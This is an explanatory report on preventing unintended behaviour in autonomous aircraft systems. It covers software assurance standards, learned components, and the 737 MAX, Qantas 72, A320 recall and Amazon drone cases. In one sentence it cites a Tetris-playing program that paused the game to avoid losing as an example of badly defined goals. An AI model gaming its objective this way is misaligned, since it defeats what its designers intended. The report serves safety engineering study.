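# Preventing unintended behaviour in autonomous aircraft systems: methods and their maturity

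## What counts as unintended behaviour, and how aircraft functions are assured

An autonomy component is hardware or software that perceives, decides or controls in flight without a pilot commanding each action. Autopilots are the oldest kind. Most such components run programs that engineers wrote from a list of requirements, but manufacturers now also want to install learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component is usually a neural network with its input and output processing. Regulators built their approval methods around written requirements, and engineers are still working out which of those methods work for learned components and how to replace the rest.

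A Boeing neural network for avoiding other aircraft provides an example of unintended behaviour. Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev examined it with Marabou, a program that searches for inputs on which a network violates a stated property. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, reported that the network always turned its aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder (less than 2,750 metres away) flying in the same direction, as the team had expected. When an intruder was coming towards it at the minimum distance, however, the network did not turn away, although nobody had programmed it to behave that way.

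Unintended behaviour is system behaviour that the designers did not want, whether or not it follows from the written requirements. A program can do exactly what its specification demands and still endanger the aircraft if the specification is wrong. Surprising behaviour is not necessarily unintended in this sense. In *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, Wojton and Porter (2020) listed past cases from which testers might learn, including move 37 in the second game that the Go-playing program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which they took to show that some unexpected behaviour is welcome.

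### Three uses of one term

In airborne software practice, unintended behaviour is defined narrowly as what a program does through code that traces to no requirement, such as a leftover test routine or code for a case that no specification mentions. Cofer points out in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that current practice ties unintended behaviour to identifiable parts of the software's structure, such as particular lines of code or an element of a model. Looking for it means going through the program and checking what each part is for.

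For learned components, assurance focuses on the inputs rather than the code. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions and inputs for which engineers design a component. Under one definition based on the ODD, any output a model gives outside that range is unintended, because nobody trained or tested the model for those conditions. The ODD comes from the car industry. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) describe how carmakers restrict a vehicle to the geography, road types, speeds and weather in which they have tested it in *AFE 87*, the final report of a machine-learning project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI). They think aviation could easily adopt the practice. The ODD for an aircraft with cameras would have to account for rain, icing, dust, changing light, viewing angle and a scratched lens.

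Defining an operational design domain (ODD) is difficult. According to the abstract of a talk, *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, engineers commonly approximate the ODD by combining the ranges of each input in the training data. The resulting box can include combinations that never occur in the data, such as high speed at low altitude, and a failure found there may not matter for certification. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define an ODD and proposes a tabular language for doing so. For PYCASX, a test system that uses neural networks for compression, the method produced a more detailed ODD than other published ones.

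The ODD usage also leaves out failures that occur inside the domain. The Boeing network failed when an intruder was flying towards the aircraft, a situation central to the domain of a collision-avoidance network.

The broadest usage covers any unwanted behaviour of the whole system, whatever its source. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board (2019), which advises the US Air Force on science and technology, used this meaning in the terms of reference for a study, *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*. Its examples came from airport luggage handling and self-driving cars. It also counted behaviour that an adversary provokes by inserting artefacts into the input data or attacking the decision process. A component can meet its requirements, stay inside its ODD and still contribute to unintended behaviour in this sense. The definition given above is the broad one,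 and the two narrower usages are best read as advice on where to look for unintended behaviour.

### The Air Force study of 2020

The board worried that as a system gains more inputs and more ways to adapt, engineers lose the ability to list what it might do. It called these "near infinite state systems", for which the range of actual behaviour can be unknowable and even the intended range may be imprecise. It judged the current ability to prevent unintended behaviour to be limited.

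Under the terms of reference, the study's members were to survey past faults in civil and military systems, classify unintended behaviours and cyber vulnerabilities, and trace them to software design, operating environment or use. They were to review theories for assessing logic errors in very large software systems and look for architectures that make such errors easier to detect. They were also to assess ways of catching unintended behaviour "beyond simple run-time limiters" and recommend research that would hold up against an adversary's countermeasures. The board scheduled a briefing to the Air Force's leaders for July 2020 and a published report for that December.

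Wojton and Porter, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, briefed the board in February 2020. Their recommendations were advice to the study, not its findings. They argued that nobody can test every situation, so a tester who certifies a system is always predicting what it will do in untested ones, and that with a black box there is no sound basis for the prediction. They therefore wanted testers to build and validate a model of what causes the system's decisions.

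They illustrated this with a ground vehicle whose goal is to stay on the road. Testers might find that it avoids the road's edge more reliably when the edge has higher contrast in the image, and conclude that contrast drives the decision. But the vehicle may actually be responding to a rise in the ground, which it measures by laser and which tends to coincide with high contrast. The testers would then wrongly predict that it will reliably avoid a bright painted edge with no kerb. Testers need far more data to model the behaviour of a single network that does everything than that of a chain of modules they can verify one at a time.

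They also asked for instruments that record a system's internal decisions throughout its service life, so that investigators can diagnose faults afterwards, and for tests of how autonomous systems behave with each other and with people. Their list of past cases supports the broad definition, because searching for stray code would not have been the obvious remedy in any of them. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes as a case of insufficient redundancy, a Tetris-playing program that paused the game as a case of badly defined goals, and the Patriot missile friendly-fire incidents to show that operator supervision "isn't a panacea".

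### From hazard to assurance level

US airworthiness rules for aeroplanes and rotorcraft require equipment to perform its intended functions "under all foreseeable operating conditions". AVIATE (2024), a research centre at the University of Illinois, says certification also aims to assure that unintended functions are improbable.

The more harm a failure could cause, the less probable it must be. Under ARP4754A, the guidelines for civil aircraft development from the standards body SAE International, engineers start with the aircraft's functions rather than its equipment. They consider what would happen if, for example, the brakes failed or a display showed the wrong altitude, and classify each outcome as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no safety effect. This class sets the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorous development must be, from A for functions whose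 failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Engineers then choose an architecture, with backups and monitors where they help, and assign each hardware or software item its own level (IDAL), based partly on that architecture.

For large transport aeroplanes, the conventional target for a catastrophic failure condition is a probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. This target covers all possible causes of the failure condition combined, not a computer program alone.

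### Requirements, tests and structural coverage

Once a software item has its level, its developers use DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software that the US standards organisation RTCA issued in 2011. (DO-254 is the equivalent for electronic hardware.) They take requirements that the system engineers have validated, refine them until a programmer can write code from them, and record which code implements which requirement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, so a passing test is evidence that the program meets a requirement.

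Requirements-based tests cannot by themselves reveal that a program also does something its requirements don't call for, so developers measure structural coverage, the extent to which those tests exercised the code. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. The tests pass, but one branch of the code never ran, and developers find that it silences the warning whenever a maintenance flag is set. They then have to find out whether a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage measures range in strictness from checking whether each statement ran to checking whether each condition in a decision could change the outcome on its own.

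A 2020 slide deck by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, quotes the official commentary that one purpose of structural coverage analysis is to help demonstrate the "absence of unintended functions". Redman and colleagues explain that this argument depends on both requirements-driven tests and a design open enough for engineers to map its structure back to those requirements. Coverage analysis exposes code that has no requirement behind it but, as the example shows, can't detect a mistaken requirement.

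### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

Counting failures in test flights is not a practical way to show that a system is reliable enough, because it would take too many hours. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). A tester who sees none can reject, at 95 per cent confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

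To bring that bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, n must reach 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft flying continuously about 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 342 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the hours required to about 4.7 billion. After 10,000 failure-free hours, more than a year of continuous flight, the bound is still 3 in 10,000 per hour, which is 300,000 times the target. These figures also assume that the test flights resemble later service and that nobody changes the software in between.

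Redman and colleagues rely on a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for the general conclusion that testing alone cannot in practice give the confidence a safety-critical function needs. Simulation can supply test hours far more cheaply, but confidence in the results then depends on the simulator. Wojton and Porter give the example of a system that judges threats partly by the angle of a gun barrel, tested in a simulator that never varies the angle. Those test hours may be worth little even if the sensor is simulated perfectly.

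Engineers can show that hardware meets the target by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent units. Two independent units that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to support the figure for one unit. Running several copies of a program does not reduce the risk from design errors in this way, because each copy makes the same mistake on the same input. Engineers therefore assign software no failure rate in the safety assessment. Redman and colleagues describe this treatment as purely qualitative, with engineers assuming that a development process of the right level has kept design errors from contributing to the hazard. The assumption rests on a judgement about the process rather than a measurement of the software, but Redman and colleagues consider it arguably justified for conventional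 software because the process has proved very effective at limiting design errors.

### What changes when a component is learned

The AFE 87 project examined how much of this still applies to machine learning. Its members included Airbus, Boeing, Collins, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales, along with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. They reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on safety assurance, though the literature as a whole was vast.

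The first difficulty is that nobody can write down the requirements for some tasks. The report's example is recognising a pedestrian. Engineers instead supply training examples in place of a specification, but Redman and colleagues do not consider these an adequate substitute. A reader can infer something about safety from a written specification, whereas a training set may be incomplete or unrepresentative and guarantees nothing about the cases it lacks.

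Tracing also fails for a neural network, because no group of weights implements a particular requirement. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), gives zero for a negative sum and otherwise leaves the sum unchanged. Printing out every weight would still not give an engineer a description of what the network is for.

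Structural coverage then loses its meaning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100 per cent coverage. A conventional program takes different paths for different inputs, but a network carries out the same calculations whatever the input. The input affects which units output zero. A network with 300 ReLU units, which is small by current standards, has up to 2³⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive units. Many of these can never occur, but a test that runs all the code still samples only one pattern, and unintended behaviour may occur in another. Cofer similarly notes that inputs unlike any in training can produce novel activations, which can lead to unexpected and possibly dangerous outputs.

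Developers can prune a neural network by removing the nodes and weights that contribute least. Redman and colleagues compare this to removing dead code, which also aims to make unintended functions less likely, and report that cuts of more than 90 per cent often reduce performance only slightly. But unlike dead code, which never runs, a node that contributes little on the available data may contribute a great deal in some rare condition that the data lack.

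Machine learning also weakens higher-level assumptions in the assurance process. The AFE 87 team quotes Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who studied machine learning in cars and concluded that engineers must assume a learned component "will periodically fail". That is hard to reconcile with a safety assessment that gives software no failure rate. The process relies heavily on reviewers at the higher levels, but they may not see what is wrong with an input, since changes too slight for a person to notice can mislead a network. A designer might run two or three separately trained networks and take the majority answer, but Redman and colleagues see no clear way to ensure that the networks are independent enough for their errors not to coincide.

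DO-178C remains useful because a trained network still runs as code on a processor, and developers can assure that code in the ordinary way. They need to do so because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues warn, there are subtle discrepancies between the powerful computers on which a model is trained and the constrained ones on which it flies. AFE 87 concluded that existing guidance is necessary but insufficient. Much of the work since then has addressed this gap, either with run-time assurance, where a trusted monitor can take control from the learned component, or with learning assurance, which extends scrutiny to the data and the training.

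The standards bodies reached much the same view a year later. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE had set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019, and in April 2021 it published a Statement of Concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee compared existing standards for software, hardware and systems with how developers usually build machine learning, to find where the standards fall short. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that existing standards are not adequate for certifying safety-critical systems with AI, and that the industry will need new means of compliance, meaning evidence and methods that a regulator accepts as showing that a rule is met. The committee's replacement standard is still in draft.

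Redman and colleagues saw another possible way forward in the Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative that specifies what an applicant must show but not how. The applicant argues that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people actually want (intent) and that the implementation matches it under foreseeable conditions (correctness). The last property, innocuity, bears directly on unintended behaviour: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not need must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Instead of looking for code without a requirement, the applicant makes a claim about consequences, which at least makes sense for a neural network. The AFE 87 team admits that supporting this claim is no easier than before. Work on it continues, and FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report rather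 than an approval, applies the properties to a learned function at the most demanding assurance level.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Everything so far concerns frozen models, whose parameters do not change once installed in the aircraft. Adaptive models keep adjusting in service. The FAA calls frozen models "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially approve only frozen models. NASA (2024) also focused on static networks trained offline in listing the evidence an applicant might need.

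In slides on its AI safety roadmap, the FAA (2024) described learned AI as creating deterministic algorithms. The AFE 87 team doubted that anyone should trust claims of repeatability for a network whose internal states nobody fully understands. The two positions are closer than they look. A frozen network of the usual kind, running on fixed hardware, gives the same output every time it receives the same input. This repeatability helps investigators reproduce faults and means that test results remain true of the component after testing, but it doesn't help predict the output for an untested input.

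Adaptive models, which keep learning in operation, are even harder to assure. Redman and colleagues list three problems: the operator no longer knows exactly which version is flying, crews cannot train for a system whose responses drift, and the model may learn the wrong thing from what it encounters. Wojton and Porter call online learning "really just online change" and say it would need continuous recertification. In 2020 they also doubted that a single aircraft could learn much in real time. They estimated that the whole planned fleet of F-35A fighters would have to fly for 200 years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five, a video-game-playing system, used in training to beat the world champions.

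The AFE 87 team recommended a slower process, in which operators collect data in service, engineers curate the data and retrain the model on the ground, and the new version is verified and certified again before it replaces the old one. The model can still improve with experience, but each aircraft flies with a fixed, approved version.

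## Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72: harmful behaviour from conventional software

Software that engineers write from requirements, with no learned component, can also do things nobody wanted. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). On both flights, a function in the flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had forced the nose down by moving a surface on the tail.

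The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight control system. Much of what follows comes from that team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

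### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The angle of attack is the angle at which an aircraft meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Without MCAS, the 737 MAX might not have met US rules on how an aircraft must handle at high angles of attack. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to make the control column heavier to pull and reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column.

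MCAS ran on one of two flight control computers, alternating between them from flight to flight. Each computer used the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side of the aircraft, so one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose. Once the angle had fallen far enough, MCAS turned the stabiliser back.

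Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. This also reset MCAS after five seconds, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the sensor reading was still high. According to KNKT, Boeing designed the reset assuming that crews would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. Pulling on the column didn't stop the movement. On other 737s, a cutout switch prevents the stabiliser from working against the column. MCAS had to work against the column, so Boeing designed the system to disable that switch while MCAS was active.

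Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The 737's trim scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, in one-degree units. From a setting of 5, two full activations with only a brief touch of the trim switch between them would drive the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. The aircraft failed to climb properly three times, and the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain then cut electrical power to the stabiliser. When he later restored it, the nose dropped again, so he cut the power once more and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They also had help from a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. A crew could therefore overcome the fault, but this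 flight does not show that most crews would do so within seconds.

Because of a separate software defect, Lion Air's pilots got no alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing required this alert on every aircraft, but the software its supplier delivered showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 per cent of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing discovered the mismatch in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Unlike the repeated activation of MCAS, which followed from its design, this was a clear failure to meet a requirement, which requirements-based tests are meant to find.

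### How the hazard assessment fell behind the design

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had already used it on a military tanker based on the 767. On the 737 MAX, they first intended it for tight turns at high speed. Boeing extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed. The aviation analysis site AirInsight quotes KNKT's conclusion that the limit on MCAS commands rose to 2.5 degrees during development.

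The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this growth through successive revisions of the software requirements. Revision C contained values for high speeds only. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Boeing did not update its safety assessment after Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case.

That assessment depended heavily on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would counter an erroneous activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees by then, which a pilot should easily overcome. A full 2.5-degree command takes about nine seconds. Boeing also concluded that several erroneous activations were no worse than one, since the crew would restore the trim after each.

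The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. The review team found no studies to support these figures. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming, and a NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond even to events they expected. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other warnings. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain's column shook continuously to warn of a stall that was not happening, while the instruments showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. Boeing did not adequately consider in its analysis how such distractions might delay a crew in noticing the trim.

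Based on these assumptions, Boeing classed unintended MCAS movement as "major" in the normal flight envelope (the usual range of speeds and manoeuvres). According to the conclusions in AirInsight, that class did not require a more rigorous analysis of the failure. For a separate "hazardous" case, the probability had to stay below 10⁻⁷. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of the envelope, so the probability of the system itself failing only had to stay below 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The review team objected that the FAA guidance containing the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for safety assessments.

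Boeing's use of a worst-case analysis added to the problem. Boeing had analysed what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings, and had already rated that combination catastrophic. Adding MCAS could not raise the rating, so Boeing did not update the analysis. It never separately analysed false readings from one sensor while the other worked normally. That failure seems less severe, but it is far more likely because it needs only one fault, and MCAS had made it much more dangerous.

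### The redesigned MCAS

In a statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to the software. MCAS now acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020.

Each change removes a task that the original safety case left to the pilots: spotting a single bad sensor, re-trimming after every activation, and acting before the stabiliser has gone too far. When the two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong, so MCAS has to stay off and the aircraft must be safe without it. For this reason, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA check the aircraft's natural stalling behaviour. In a limited simulator session with MCAS switched off, the review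 team noted nothing unsafe in high-speed turns.

Comparing sensors also fails to detect an error if both give the same wrong reading, for example because both have iced up. The limit on stabiliser movement still protects the aircraft in that case, which is a reason to have both safeguards.

### Qantas Flight 72

More sensors would not by themselves have prevented the upset on Qantas Flight 72, because the Airbus A330 already had three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs). These units supply airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data to three flight control primary computers. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one ADIRU began sending brief false values, or spikes, on all its flight data, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). Two minutes later, the flight control computers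 reacted to spikes in angle of attack by commanding the nose down.

The dives lasted only seconds but threw people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records injuries to at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injuries were serious. The pilots regained control and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia. An earlier ATSB update confirmed that the other two ADIRUs had worked correctly throughout.

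The computers had an algorithm for filtering out bad angle-of-attack data. Airbus told the investigators that the algorithm would stop most kinds of error, including a runaway reading, from influencing the controls, according to interim-report text reposted by a user of a pilots' forum (petermcleland, 2009, *AF447*). However, the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) explains that "in a very specific situation" multiple spikes from a single ADIRU could produce a nose-down command. The news magazine Australian Aviation describes the problem as several spikes within a short span.

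A simplified filter, not Airbus's actual code, shows why timing can matter. Suppose that when a reading jumps suddenly, the computer ignores it and uses the last good value for one second, then accepts the next reading. A single spike lasting a fifth of a second does no harm, because the reading is back to normal by the end of that second. But if another spike is under way at that moment, the computer accepts it as real, though it would have ignored the same spike half a second earlier. A sensor stuck at a wrong value is easier to deal with, because the computer has time to compare it with the other two sensors and reject it.

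This kind of fault easily escapes testing. Engineers tend to test a filter against the failures they have thought of, such as a stuck sensor, a runaway value or a single spike, and a filter like this passes all of those tests. Structural coverage would not expose the gap either, because ordinary tests can run every line of code without producing the harmful sequence. Longer flight testing would probably not have found it, since Australian Aviation reports that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

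Investigators knew of two other occasions on which an ADIRU had malfunctioned in a similar way without the aircraft pitching down. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one ADIRU could not affect it.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, who diverted to Tampa. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. According to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*, Airbus said its analysis showed that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

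Computers store numbers as patterns of ones and zeros, and a high-energy particle can flip a one to a zero or a zero to a one. For example, flipping the first digit of 0101, which is binary for 5, gives 1101, which is 13. The program then uses the wrong number, even if its code has no errors and every sensor is working.

The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which sends commands to the surfaces that control pitch. An emergency directive issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on 28 November 2025, EASA (2025), identified the L104 version as affected and the L103+ version as serviceable. Airlines had to replace L104 with L103+ before the next flight, except that they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The US regulator,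 the FAA, adopted the matching order in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* explains that the fix for newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent software update, while some older ones needed new hardware. Going back to older software does nothing about radiation, so the fix makes sense only if the older version handles corrupted data better. *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* (Hepher, 2025) reports that Thales, the computer's manufacturer, told Reuters that the function in question relied on software Thales was not responsible for.

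The cause remains less certain than in the other two cases. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still called the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. It warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

### What could have caught each fault

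The hazard assessment was where engineers could have found the flaw in MCAS. Engineers testing the software against its requirements would have passed it, because it lowered the nose when the angle-of-attack reading was high, as specified. When Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, engineers needed to repeat the assessment and reconsider what one false sensor reading could do and how far pilots could be relied on. They could then have tested their conclusions in a simulator, with all the false warnings sounding, on airline pilots who had not been told what would happen. Boeing had undertaken to follow ARP4754A, which already contained guidance for assessing a function as a whole.

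Finding the Qantas fault required a more systematic search of inputs. Simulating two spikes in succession with every gap from zero to five seconds, in steps of a hundredth of a second, takes 500 runs. Adding 50 possible durations and 50 possible heights brings the total to 1.25 million, which is still feasible. The hard part is thinking to test a second spike. Engineers can instead start from the result that must not happen and require that no sequence of data from a single ADIRU, whatever its timing, can cause a nose-down command. They can then try to prove the requirement or search for a counterexample without first listing the ways an ADIRU might fail.

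Neither approach would necessarily catch corruption inside the computer. A proof about a program normally assumes that the hardware stores its numbers correctly. Testers can instead flip bits while the software runs and check whether it detects the change or keeps the resulting command within safe limits. If Airbus's explanation is right, repeating these tests after each software update would have been the best chance of catching the A320 problem, because the older version was acceptable and the newer one was not.

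### Organisation or technique

Many people see the 737 MAX crashes as failures of organisation more than of engineering technique. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) that the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate.

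The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's organisation. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers doing this work. Information about MCAS was spread across several documents, none of which gave FAA specialists a clear view of the whole system. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

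The objection is largely right about the outdated safety assessment, because Boeing had a suitable method and did not apply it fully. But some of the weaknesses were in the methods that Boeing and the FAA followed. The review team concluded that Boeing had followed the rule for approving changes to an existing aircraft, and that the rule did not adequately address how changes add up and interact. The four-second figure for pilots' reaction time came from official guidance. A larger and more independent FAA office using that figure would have calculated the same 1.1 degrees of movement and might well have accepted it.

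Organisational reform also can't guarantee that every assumption will be right, so the review team wanted flight-critical functions to tolerate faults as far as practicable, even in situations their designers had not foreseen. If the original MCAS had compared its two sensors, a single false reading would not have activated it, regardless of how badly Boeing had misjudged the pilots.

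## Amazon's MK30 delivery drones: crashes after a software update

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their motors in flight and fell onto the company's test range at Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, six-propeller aircraft that take off, fly and land without a pilot. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when it cut its motors at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. These details come from Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The crashes seem to have started with a false reading that no other sensor overruled, similar to MCAS, which could act on one faulty sensor.

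### What investigators established

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, published a one-sentence probable cause. According to the copy in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a recent software update led to "an improper altitude indication", which caused the aircraft to lose engine power in flight. The sentence does not mention lidar, rain or landing sensors.

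Bloomberg reported, citing NTSB documents, that the false height came from the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of light pulses. The software shut down the propellers because the readings indicated that the aircraft had landed. According to the NTSB, Bloomberg reported, the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

Rain can cause false lidar readings because drops also reflect light. From 217 feet (66 metres), an echo from the ground takes about 440 billionths of a second to return, while an echo from a raindrop one metre below the sensor takes about 7. If the software uses the raindrop's echo, it calculates a height of one metre. DroneDJ (2025), retelling Bloomberg's story, said the update increased the lidar's sensitivity. That would be consistent with false readings from rain, since a more sensitive lidar detects more of the weak echoes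 from drops, but Bloomberg's wording was less specific.

The update's role in the crashes is an official finding, but the role of rain is disputed, and sources disagree on whether any was falling. Bloomberg described a light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was none in the area that day. Both accounts could be right if the investigators relied on a weather station, which could easily miss a brief shower. For a later crash at Pendleton, they used an observation made at the airport, a nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident.

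### From a false height to stopped motors

On Bloomberg's account, the failure had three steps:

1. The lidar gave a false height while the drone was still about 200 feet up.
2. The software inferred from that height that the drone had landed.
3. The software stopped the motors.

A drone should stop its motors after landing, because spinning propellers are dangerous to anyone nearby. If the software concluded from the lidar alone that the drone had landed, that inference was the weak point. A fall from 217 feet lasts about four seconds, which leaves little time to notice the mistake and restart six motors.

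Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two more sensors for detecting a landing, called squat switches, which are metal prongs under the aircraft that the ground pushes in at touchdown. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, the motors would have kept running after a false lidar reading at 200 feet, because neither switch would have been pressed.

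Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacks this backup. Amazon called the report misleading, and its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. But she said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, so Amazon does not seem to dispute the removal. Bloomberg could not establish the reason for the removal. One source suggested that Amazon no longer needed the switches for landing in customers' gardens, because the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet.

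Kudrna's objection has some merit because switches can also fail. A prong might jam, or sink into soft ground without being pushed in, leaving the drone on the ground with its propellers turning. The two-of-three rule tolerates one such fault, but it gives the wrong result if a switch sticks in the landed position while the lidar is also misreading.

Adding more lidars would have helped less than keeping the switches, because the same shower could make all the lidars give wrong readings. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The two crashes, four minutes apart, look like one because the aircraft shared a design and flew in the same weather. A useful second check has to depend on something that rain does not affect in the same way, such as contact with the ground, air pressure or satellite positioning. Even a crude rule could have prevented the crashes by keeping the motors running while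 the pressure altimeter showed the drone more than 20 feet above the pad.

### The pause and the fix

Amazon suspended customer deliveries in Texas and Arizona on 17 January 2025. It told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were not the "primary reason" for the suspension and that tests at the closed site were meant to push aircraft "past their limits". Testing past limits is a weak explanation for the December crashes, because dropping a package and returning to a landing pad is routine for the drone, and light rain, if there was any, is normal weather.

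Amazon said it paused deliveries because dust around its Phoenix-area base could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to inaccurate altitude data. Like rain, dust puts small particles between a lidar and the ground. The FAA approved Amazon's updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries had resumed by the end of the month (Commercial UAV News, 2025).

Kudrna told Bloomberg that the drone now used multiple sensor inputs and that this eliminated the possibility of an errant lidar reading causing an accident. She declined to describe how the inputs worked, so outsiders can't judge whether they are independent or whether the same dust could distort several of them at once.

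### Testing an update

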